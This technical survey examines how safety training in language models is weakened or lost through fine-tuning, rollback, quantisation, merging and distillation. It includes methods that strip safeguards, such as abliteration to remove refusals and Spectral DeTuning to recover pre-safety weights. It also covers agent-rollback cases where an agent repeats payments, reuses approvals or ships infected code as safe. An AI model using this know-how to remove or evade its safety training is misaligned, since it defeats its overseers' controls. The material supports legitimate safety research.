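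Harmful training also has effects that remain after correction. Huang and colleagues trained models to misbehave and then corrected them, but the models misbehaved again after a few steps of renewed harmful training. A tester who saw only the corrected models' clean scores would have no warning of this.

### Curvature

Fine-tuning can also weaken a penalty by bending towards the directions in weight space that safety depends on, even if it starts at right angles to them. In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated tasks usually pull in almost perpendicular directions. If safety depends on only a few directions, the penalty ought to survive as long as fine-tuning stays at right angles to them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can start at right angles and then bend towards these sensitive directions.

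Let θ(t) be the weights after training for a time t, θ* the weights at the start, g the gradient of the fine-tuning error there, and H the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. For short times,

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The first term is the initial push and the second is the bend. If g has almost no component along the safety-sensitive directions, the first term does almost no harm. Hg may still have one, since a gradient can turn as the weights move. Call the size of that component γ, weighted by how sensitive safety is to it. The movement that matters is then about ½γt². Near its best point, a skill declines with the square of the movement, so

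loss of alignment ≥ about ½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 2⁴, or 16. If the bound were 0.001 after 10 steps, it would be 0.016 after 20 and 0.256 after 40. This growth could look like a long quiet period followed by a sudden collapse. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, movement along them grows with t and the loss grows with t², so doubling the time multiplies the loss by only 4. For very short times, though, this loss is larger than the one that grows with t⁴.

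The proof needs several conditions:

- The starting model is already optimal for the skill in question.
- A few directions account for nearly all of the skill's sensitivity.
- Fine-tuning starts almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The bend towards them has at least the size γ.
- Training follows the gradient smoothly, whereas real training takes separate, noisy steps.
- The time is short enough for the approximation to hold.

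Even a small initial overlap ε weakens the result by subtracting εt from the guaranteed movement. The bound then guarantees no movement until t is greater than 2ε/γ, and the approximation may have failed by that point. The bound also applies only to the log-probability of ideal answers. The share of dangerous requests a model answers may follow a different curve, and it can't exceed 100%.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of this theory on two small models and seven datasets. They confirmed that the sensitivity of safe answers to weight changes is concentrated in a few directions. They also computed an overlap score for how far the total change in the weights went along those directions. After full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones but missed one damaging selection from Alpaca. It showed no clear relation to harm after LoRA.

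The score is based only on the total change, so it can't show whether the weights moved straight towards the sensitive directions or turned towards them later. The experiments did not measure the fourth power. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable under their conditions, but those conditions evidently don't always hold. On a five-point scale where 1 is harmless, a small Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

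There is also some tension with the routing account. Both groups found that safety depends on a few directions, but Springer and colleagues' explanation requires those directions to be sharply sensitive when fine-tuning starts. Guo and colleagues found that refusal training had made the directions much less sensitive, and that the sharp sensitivity returned during fine-tuning.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pre-trained behaviour, because pre-training used much more data than alignment training. The paper calls this elasticity.

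One argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next token probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts a dataset well therefore compresses it well, and training on several datasets amounts to finding one code for all of them. A dataset much larger than the others dominates that code because it makes up most of the text being compressed.

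Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset D₁, such as the pre-training text, a much smaller dataset D₂ for alignment, and an even smaller addition D₃. They compare how quickly the compression of D₁ and D₂ changes as D₃ grows:

rate of change for D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of change for D₁

The vertical bars stand for the amount of data. If there were 10,000 times as much pre-training text as alignment data, a small addition would change the compression of the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as that of the pre-training text, apart from the constant. The researchers compare this with two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one much further.

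The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, so each keeps its share of influence. In fine-tuning, however, the model trains on D₃ last, without the earlier data, which can now influence the model only through its past effect on the weights. The theorem doesn't account for the weights or the order of training. It also assumes that the probabilities in all three datasets follow the same statistical distribution.

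The signs are also inconsistent. By definition, a higher compression score means better compression, but the text treats a higher score as worse. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the alignment data compresses better as D₃ grows. This inconsistency affects the conclusion that alignment suffers, but not the relation to dataset size.

The experiments are stronger evidence because their training really is sequential. In one set, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive points of fine-tuning, paired them, and trained each model on the other's answers. Training the later model on the earlier one's answers gave a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The error may also have been lower just because the earlier model's answers were easier to predict.

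In another set of experiments, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The scores of models with more of the first training fell faster at the start and then levelled off. Scores also fell faster in larger models, and in TinyLlama when it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion. The TinyLlama comparison tests the size of the earlier dataset in the right order of training, which the theorem does not. But the test is not clean, because a later pre-training checkpoint also differs in other ways, including how capable it is.

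Ji and colleagues found the same rebound when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. Huang and colleagues saw it with safety too, when models trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps on harmless data. The rebound can therefore move a model away from harm as well as towards it.

Huang and colleagues explain the rebound without any reference to the amount of pre-training data. Each step of supervised training raises the probability of the target text and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently tends to write. In the simplest version of their theory, which treats all prompts as equally related, the second effect on a model's alignment is

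rebound = −S × Σpᵢ² + (1 − S) × Σqᵢ²

S is the probability of an aligned answer, the pᵢ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens in aligned answers, and the qᵢ are those in other answers. The sum of squares is 1 if there is only one possible token and 0.1 if ten are equally likely. With S = 0.9 and ten equally likely openings for unaligned answers, the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89 if every refusal opens with the same token, and −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08 if refusals have ten equally likely openings. So a model that always refuses in the same words should lose its refusals faster.

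Their experiments supported this. Models trained on a fixed refusal template lost safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when compared at the same level of safety. The same happened when the later training used Alpaca, a dataset they chose because it has little to do with safety. However, Alpaca was not quite neutral, because every model had already trained on it at the start of the experiment, and the researchers found that models relearn familiar data faster.

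### An edit can survive after its effect has gone

Fine-tuning can also bring a behaviour back without reversing the weight change that suppressed it. To measure this effect, Glass and colleagues directly edited the weights of five models, each with 3 to 14 billion weights, to change their behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models and measured the behaviour and the edit separately.

Their main edit removed refusals by abliteration, so it worked in the opposite direction to a safety penalty. They recorded each model's internal signals on prompts that trigger refusals and on prompts that don't, and took the difference between the averages as the refusal direction d, scaled to length 1. They then changed the matrices that write to the model's internal signal:

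W′ = W − a d dᵀW

Setting a = 1 removes the component of the matrix's output along d, and smaller values reduce it. The edit lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which about one example in a thousand is a refusal, then raised the average refusal rate back to 61%. The average persistence score was 0.31, meaning that fine-tuning had undone 69% of the edit's effect. Results varied widely, with Llama-3-8B keeping 56% of the effect and SOLAR-10.7B keeping none. Reinforcement learning on other data undid only 2% on average, but the two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself undoes less of an edit.

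To see what had happened to the edit itself, Glass and colleagues defined a vector recovery ratio:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖)

The three matrices are those of the fine-tuned, edited and original models, and ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly a matrix writes along d. If that strength was 10 originally, 0 after the edit and 0.1 after fine-tuning, ρ is 0.01, meaning 1% of the original strength has returned. ρ averaged 0.4% across all 20 runs, which included a second edit that made answers shorter, and 1.0% across the runs where refusals returned. It never exceeded 2% in any run.

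Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction, d, as along a random direction, but the new pattern of weights barely resembled the one the edit had removed. How much of the behaviour returned did not correlate significantly with how much of that pattern did. The models must have started refusing by some other means, which the study doesn't identify.

The training data seems to have mattered. The edit for shorter answers, which conflicted little with the OpenOrca data, kept 73% of its effect on average under the same supervised training. But two of the five models lost most of the effect, and the researchers did not vary the number of refusals in the data, so the data's role is only a plausible guess.

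How much of an edit's effect appears to remain also depends on the baseline. Fine-tuning SOLAR without the edit raised its refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the edited version ended at 62% after the same fine-tuning. None of the edit's effect remained when the edited version was compared with the original model, but about 23% remained when it was compared with the model fine-tuned without the edit.

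So an auditor who finds D, the penalty's change to the weights, almost intact can't conclude that it still controls the model's behavior. The experiment tested an edit along one known direction. A trained penalty is more diffuse, but that makes it harder to say which part of D should remain.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these accounts can be true together. Refusal training could act mainly on the first few tokens, through connections in the last layers, and fine-tuning could disturb those connections either directly or along a curved path. Gradient conflict would then affect how fast the disturbance happens. The accounts differ on whether harmless data must overlap with safety at the start of fine-tuning to weaken refusal, and on whether the amount of pre-training matters in itself.

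One experiment could test most of this. Researchers would pre-train small models on different amounts of the same kind of text and penalise each until they all refused equally often. They would then fine-tune every model on two harmless datasets. The datasets would produce gradients of similar size, but only one dataset's gradients would overlap with the safety-sensitive directions at the start. The researchers would save the weights after every step and record the log-probability of each token in the refusals.

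| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Gradient conflict | Only the overlapping dataset does much damage, which at first grows roughly with t² |
| Curvature | The other dataset also does damage, which grows at least as fast as t⁴ |
| Elasticity | More pre-training makes refusals fade faster on both datasets, and answers drift towards the pre-trained model's |
| Shallow alignment | The first few tokens change first, and holding them steady prevents most of the damage |
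| Output routing | Putting back only the last layers' earlier weights restores most refusals |

A second round of fine-tuning should block all movement along the sensitive directions, recomputing them at every step. If refusals survived, movement along those directions would be the likely cause of the damage. If refusals disappeared anyway, the training would have bypassed the penalty while leaving it intact, as happened in the steering experiment, and blocking movement along those directions would not be enough to preserve the behaviour.

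## Rollback: restoring or reconstructing earlier weights

Loading a checkpoint saved before the penalty removes the penalty's whole effect at once, so the persistence score is 0, apart from chance differences between test runs. Fine-tuning instead weakens the penalty by an amount that is hard to predict.

A rollback also removes everything the developers did after that checkpoint. Suppose they added a penalty D, then an update E₁ that corrected errors in arithmetic, then an update E₂ that stopped the model revealing private data. The current weights are

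W₀ + D + E₁ + E₂

and loading W₀ removes all three changes. Someone who had saved every version could subtract D alone, but training produced E₁ and E₂ on top of D, and they may not work properly without it. Loading W₀ + D instead would keep the penalty and lose only the later fixes.

### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

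OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had also included work on memory and fresher data, so users presumably lost those improvements too.

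The rollback could make GPT-4o no better than it had been before. In its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the restored version more balanced and said it was still testing new fixes. Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought fixing sycophancy would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI's release checks had not included a test for sycophancy. Its posts also don't include the rates needed to calculate how much of the earlier behavior the rollback restored.

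A company can avoid a rollback by not releasing a bad update. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

### Why nobody can recall released weights

ChatGPT users reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could replace the model for everyone. This control also let OpenAI deprecate GPT-4o, restore access during the release of GPT-5 after some paying users asked for more time, and schedule its retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

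The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw a version that people have already downloaded. If it finds a fault in version 1 and publishes version 2, trained with a stronger penalty, everyone who downloaded version 1 can keep running and sharing it. Deleting version 1 from the official page stops only new downloads from that page. A manufacturer can build devices that check a signed version number and refuse old models, but anyone who has the old file can run it on another machine.

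### Penalties in a removable module

A penalty kept in a separate LoRA file disappears when the operator unloads the file. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, compared such removable modules with direct changes to the shared weights. Unloading the module restored the original model to within numerical precision, because the design leaves the original weights unchanged. Models with altered shared weights still differed from the original after a reset.

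Konduru measures restoration with a recoverability factor:

R = 1 − K(original, restored) / K(original, adapted)

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's and is 0 when they match. If K is 0.8 for the adapted model and 0.2 for the restored one, recoverability R is 0.75. When the module contains a safety penalty, perfect recoverability (R = 1) means the penalty is completely lost (P = 0).

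A separate file lets an auditor check that it is the approved one and then run the model with and without it, which provides the baseline B₀ that outside testers usually lack. But an operator who forgets to load the file gets a model that runs normally without the penalty, and may not notice. Merging the file into W₀ prevents this mistake.

Several altered models with the same parent can reveal the parent's weights, even without a saved copy. Konduru argues that nobody can reliably undo a change to a model's weights without a saved copy of the originals, which may be true when only one altered model is available.

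### Reconstructing a parent from its descendants

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, demonstrated this for models fine-tuned with LoRA and then merged. Suppose a company keeps its original model private but releases several descendants, each fine-tuned separately. For any one matrix W in the original, descendant i has

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ

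where Mᵢ is the change made by that descendant's LoRA training. W is the same in all of them. The Mᵢ differ, but each has low rank, which means that it is the product of two thin matrices. The method, called Spectral DeTuning, searches for the W and the Mᵢ that minimise

Σ ‖Wᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², with the rank of each Mᵢ at most r

The double bars and the square stand for the sum of the squared entries. The search therefore looks for one matrix that differs from each descendant only by a low-rank change.

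Without the limit on rank, any guess at W would fit, because each Mᵢ could make up the difference. The limit rules out nearly all guesses, because very few matrices are products of two such thin ones. With two descendants, many choices of W can still fit, but further descendants narrow them down.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, a language model whose original weights they could check against. They reconstructed the weights once from 12 descendants trained on example answers and once from 8 trained on preferences between answers. The table gives the error as the base-10 logarithm of the average squared difference from the original weights, so a value lower by 1 means a tenth of the squared error.

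| Descendants | One descendant | Average of all | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, supervised | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| 8, preference-trained | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

Plain averaging helped little because the separate changes did not cancel out. The reconstruction's typical error per weight was about 8,000 times smaller than a single descendant's in the supervised case and about a million times smaller in the preference case. The method also worked on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using five adapters that users had posted on a public marketplace.

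The reconstructed Mistral's text matched the original's far more closely than the descendants' text did. The study did not report how often the reconstructed model gave harmful answers, but its weights were so close to the original's that a penalty held in the Mᵢ should have lost practically all its effect.

The method needs several models fine-tuned from the same parent, and it works only on LoRA changes. Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in ways that are not low-rank, which Horwitz and colleagues call probably the hardest case. In 2024 they knew of no foundation model that came in several variants and had received its safety training through LoRA, so their result was a warning about future releases.

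The search can also recover only what the variants share. If a developer trains the penalty into the parent model before making the variants, the reconstructed parent will contain the penalty. A company that plans to release several LoRA variants therefore has a reason to do its safety training on the parent first.

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) have since proposed one in *LoREnc* for models that run on phones and other customer devices. The developer removes from each matrix the low-rank part that contributes most to it, and ships only the remainder. Authorised adapters supply the missing part, using keys held in secure hardware. Because the shipped models share a damaged matrix, even an accurate estimate of it is of little use.

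In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the reconstruction error stayed high as the attacker collected more adapters, and the defence required less than 1% more computation. The defence was less effective against fine-tuning. The original model scored 0.267 on how well its images matched their descriptions, while the protected model scored 0.118 without the keys. Fine-tuning on 100,000 samples raised the protected model's score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues aim for practical resistance, not a cryptographic guarantee, and they do not consider leaked keys. The defence also cannot help a model whose full weights are already public.

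### Using earlier weights for repair

Earlier weights can also restore a penalty that fine-tuning has damaged. If a customer's fine-tuning has turned an aligned model W₀ + D into W₀ + D + E, a full rollback would bring back the refusals but discard everything the customer trained. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, reset only selected weights to their aligned values. The repaired model has the weights

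W₀ + D + m ⊙ E

where m contains a 1 for each weight that keeps its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each one that returns to its aligned value. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If m were all zeros, this would be a full rollback.

To choose which weights to reset, Yang and colleagues ran 256 harmful prompts through the aligned and fine-tuned models and compared their average internal signals about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In each of up to 20 rounds, they reset at most 0.2% of the weights, picking those that seemed most useful for bringing the two averages closer together. If performance on the customer's task fell too far in the first five rounds, they started again and undid a fifth of the resets in every round.

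They repaired 125 models, made by training five language models on five tasks with varying amounts of harmful data mixed in. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance fell by 2.93%. The five aligned models had averaged about 3.7% before fine-tuning, so the repaired models gave harmful answers less often than the originals. However, a company that repairs a customer's model may be unable to measure the drop in task performance, because it may lack the customer's test data.

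Another repair method adds a refusal signal without resetting any weights. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction d from the aligned model and write it into the fine-tuned one:

W′ = W + α d dᵀ Π W

α sets the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful prompts. The edit adds a term to strengthen refusals, whereas abliteration subtracts a similar one to suppress them.

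The aligned model was a better source for the refusal direction than the model damaged by fine-tuning, which is a practical reason to keep old checkpoints. In a preliminary test on a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical data, an automated search for text that makes a model comply succeeded on 31% of requests. Adding the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction lowered this to 25%, and adding the aligned model's direction at the same layer lowered it to 4%.

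The full method gave uneven results. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after repairing two models trained on financial data.

| Test | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dangerous requests | 0 → 0 | 21 → 0 |
| Dangerous requests about finance | 8.45 → 7.05 | 71.83 → 7.04 |
| Automated search for text that forces compliance | 62 → 47 | 66 → 1 |
| Attack prompts refined by another model | 28 → 0 | 8 → 10 |

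The Gemma model improved most overall but also had the worst side effects. It lost 5 points on a test of yes-or-no questions, and its refusals of harmless instructions rose by 1.3 percentage points. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit separately for each model, so a developer would probably have to do the same for each new model.

The medical Llama model had weakened mainly because earlier layers were passing on less of the refusal signal. The signal written at the edited layer had fallen by roughly a quarter, and almost none of that loss came from changes to the layer's own weights. The edit compensates for the loss at that layer and leaves the fine-tuning in place.

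### Costs stored in an agent's state

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a banking service. The software around it may record, outside the model's weights, what the agent has spent and which approvals it has used. Many agent programs save this state so that an operator can rewind after an error. Rewinding does not change the weights, so a trained penalty survives in full, but records of later spending and approvals are lost if they were kept only in that state. If an agent with a budget of $1,000 pays out $500 and someone restores its state from before the payment, its records show $1,000 again, although the money has gone.

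An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment it has already made. In *ACRFence* (2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues describe an agent that sends $500 to Bob, then crashes because a service Bob controls returns a malformed receipt. The software restores the state from before the transfer, and the agent tries again. Banks normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the language model generates a new number on the second attempt, so the bank accepts the request as a new payment.

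Zheng and colleagues tested this with an agent and simulated services. The agent repeated the irreversible action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The difference is clear, but ten trials are too few to estimate the repeat rate after a restore precisely, since a true rate of 74% would still produce ten repeats out of ten about one time in twenty.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse a single-use approval. In one scenario, an agent gets a manager's single-use permission to delete a customer's data and deletes it. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and directs it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse the permission succeeded when the service checked only that it was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used permissions.

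Restoring only part of an agent's state creates a different problem. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent remove malicious code from a software project and run a security check, which the project passed. A rollback restored the infected files but left the passing result in the agent's records, and the agent released the infected version as safe. They found no general mechanism that ties outside effects to checkpoints in the 12 agent systems they reviewed.

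Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the state that a restore rewinds. After a restore, it compares each new action with the log. If the agent repeats an earlier payment, ACRFence returns the recorded result without paying again. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the payment, shows the earlier entry and requires the agent to start an explicitly separate branch of work. It also warns the agent about approvals it has already used.

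A language model would make these comparisons, and it could misjudge them or be deliberately deceived. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence. In their approval experiment, however, the service's list of used permissions worked only because rewinding the agent could not change it, which supports the principle behind ACRFence.

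## Copies, distilled students, merged models and replacements

Developers also make models that copy, build on or replace old ones. These range from exact copies, which have all of the original's weights, to successors trained from scratch, which may share only its name.

### Exact copies

An exact copy of a model, such as downloaded open weights, keeps the full effect of its training penalties but doesn't receive later changes to the original. Suppose a company installs a model on a hospital's servers in March, then in June trains its own copy with a new penalty for unsafe advice about drug doses. The hospital's copy won't reflect that training until someone installs the new version. If a September update to the company's model weakens the effect of a penalty used before March, the hospital's March copy is unaffected. A safety test of the company's current model therefore doesn't cover the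 hospital's.

### Quantised copies

Operators often store weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32, so that a model fits on a smaller machine. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Simple quantisation spaces those values evenly and rounds each weight to the nearest one:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Here N is the number of bits, max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group, and Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. Suppose Δ is 0.25 and a penalty moved one weight from 0.52 to 0.55. Both values round to 0.5, so rounding erases the penalty's effect on this weight. With 8 bits, Δ is 16 times smaller, about 0.0156. The values then round to about 0.516 and 0.547, and the change survives.

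*QUAIL* (2026) extends this argument to a whole model, where many weights are likely to round to the same value before and after an update smaller than half a step. If weights are spread evenly between the grid points, a change of 0.03 with a step of 0.25 leaves 1 − 0.03/0.25, or 88%, of them at the same rounded value. The other 12% are close enough to a rounding boundary to move a full step. Rounding therefore turns a small, widespread update into fewer, larger changes, which may not have the same effect on behaviour.

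Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, can bring back knowledge that developers had removed. They applied six unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The four methods that included a term to protect the model's other knowledge left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Two more elaborate kinds of 4-bit quantisation were no better than simple rounding at keeping the knowledge from returning.

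The table shows how closely models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the original text before and after one of the four methods. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

| Precision | Original model | Unlearned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.8 | 13.0 | 86.8 |
| 8-bit | 99.0 | 12.4 | 86.6 |
| 4-bit | 85.3 | 75.6 | 9.7 |

At 4 bits, 9.7 points of the original 86.8-point gap remain, or about 11%. Comparing the 4-bit unlearned model with the full-precision original would give a persistence score of 0.28, but quantisation alone lowered the original model's score by 14.5 points, so a tester should quantise the baseline model too.

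Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to small updates. Three unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less to avoid damaging the rest of the model, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained at rates of up to 0.0003. When the researchers raised the rate and updated only the most relevant parts of the network, one method's score after 4-bit quantisation fell from 66.0 to 0. With another method, the same changes cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

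Newer unlearning methods have withstood quantisation better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantisation raised its model's score for reproducing news articles by 4.69 points, to 5.79. The four methods that Zhang and colleagues tested had scores of 25 to 34 on the same benchmark. The newer model's score for answering questions about the articles rose more, by 9.43 points to 28.80. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit storage caused some loss of general ability. Quantisation doesn't always undo unlearning, but a developer can't tell whether it will by testing only the full-precision model.

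Rounding may also weaken a penalty without cancelling it, because it slightly changes nearly every weight. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found that adding a little random noise to the weights of safety-trained models could substantially weaken their safe behaviour. They include quantisation among the changes that can do the same.

### Merged models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Averaging the models from before and after the penalty, W₀ and W₁, gives

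W = aW₁ + (1 − a)W₀ = W₀ + aD

so a merge with a = 0.5 halves every entry of D, but not necessarily its effect on behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score s rises in a straight line with a. If s goes from −3 to 5, the refusal rate is 5% without the penalty, 73% with half of it and 99% with all of it, so half of D gives a persistence score of 0.72. If s goes from −7 to 3, the rates are 0.1%, 12% and 95%, and half of D gives only 0.12. In a real network even the score need not follow a straight line, because each layer transforms the output of the one before.

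Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues found a contrast of about this size in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026). They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small language model, to refuse dangerous requests disguised in various ways, and another to grade how harmful medical prompts are. They then averaged the two copies equally.

| Skill | Starting model | Copy trained for it | Merged model | Persistence score |
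|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing disguised requests | 28.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% | 0.88 |
| Grading harm correctly | 0.3% | 77.0% | 12.7% | 0.16 |

Refusal survived the merge even though the grading copy alone refused only 0.8% of the disguised requests. The two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they did not simply cancel each other. But the refusal update was four to five times as large in every layer, and the refusal copy had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the grading copy.

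Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal copy on 9,000 examples to test whether the amount of data explained the result. Grading accuracy after plain averaging was still only 10.5%, so the imbalance in data can't be the whole cause. Persistence also depended on the merging method. The retrained copy's refusal training had a persistence score of 0.62 with plain averaging but 0.01 with DARE-TIES, which randomly drops some changes before combining the rest. All these results come from one small model and one pair of skills, so they show that persistence can vary widely but don't provide typical values.

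Developers also have a reason to dilute safety training deliberately. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that post-training makes models overconfident. For Gemma-3-12B, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.02 to 0.53. Blending the model with its own pre-trained version reduced the mismatch. For the two largest Gemma models, the best blend was also more than four percentage points more accurate than the post-trained model. The best blending weight, a, was often around 0.4 to 0.5.

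Toxic output increased as the blend moved towards the pre-trained model, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier note that no blend was less safe than the pre-trained model. That is a low standard, since the pre-trained model never had the full safety training.

### Distilled students

In distillation, the student trains to reduce the average of

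K(teacher's answer to x, student's answer to x)

over the training prompts x, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output probabilities. In a cheaper version, the student trains only on the teacher's written answers. A prompt outside the training set contributes nothing to either. If the teacher refuses to help make a nerve agent but every training prompt is about recipes or spreadsheets, the student never sees that refusal. A student that has its own safety training may even lose some of it, as in other fine-tuning on harmless data.

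Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They distilled three safety-trained teachers into smaller safety-trained students using the Dolly instructions. Each student trained either on plain text or in the chat format, which adds special markers around each turn of a conversation. All the tests used the chat format. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where each student deteriorated most.

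| Student | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

On another test, the Llama student rose only from 3.0% to 5.0%. For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in the chat format, without a teacher, did about the same damage. The teachers' safety training evidently gave these students little protection.

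In Budathoki and colleagues' results, using the chat format for both student and teacher seems to matter more than the student's format alone, although they conclude that the student's format is the main cause. The Gemma student's rate was 18.3% when only the student used the chat format, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did.

Other studies find that a teacher's restrictions don't reliably transfer to the student. *DART* (2026) trained a model to judge when treating demographic groups differently is justified, and found that the student acquired the teacher's reasoning without the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-trained models, but they also leaked less private information.

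### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that its training data doesn't visibly contain, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes outputs that contain anything else, and another copy of the same model trains on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

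Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. Let the student have weights W₀ and the teacher W₀ + D, with D small. On any input, their outputs differ by about JD, where J is a matrix describing how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

ηJᵀJD

where η is the step size. The overlap of this movement with D is ηDᵀJᵀJD = η‖JD‖², which is never negative. The step therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's update, or at worst leaves it neutral, even if the input is a list of numbers. In principle, part of a penalty could pass to a student this way. With different starting weights, J differs between the two models and the guarantee disappears.

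*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether a teacher and student need a shared starting point for a preference to pass between them. The researchers gave small teacher models a preference for an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. Control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

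| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

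Teacher and student therefore don't need to share starting weights, but the effect was much stronger when they were the same model. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's language. Official descriptions of a model's origins can also be wrong even when nobody has a motive to deceive. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models, supposedly with different starting weights, had the same ones, so they had to retrain two models for the comparison.

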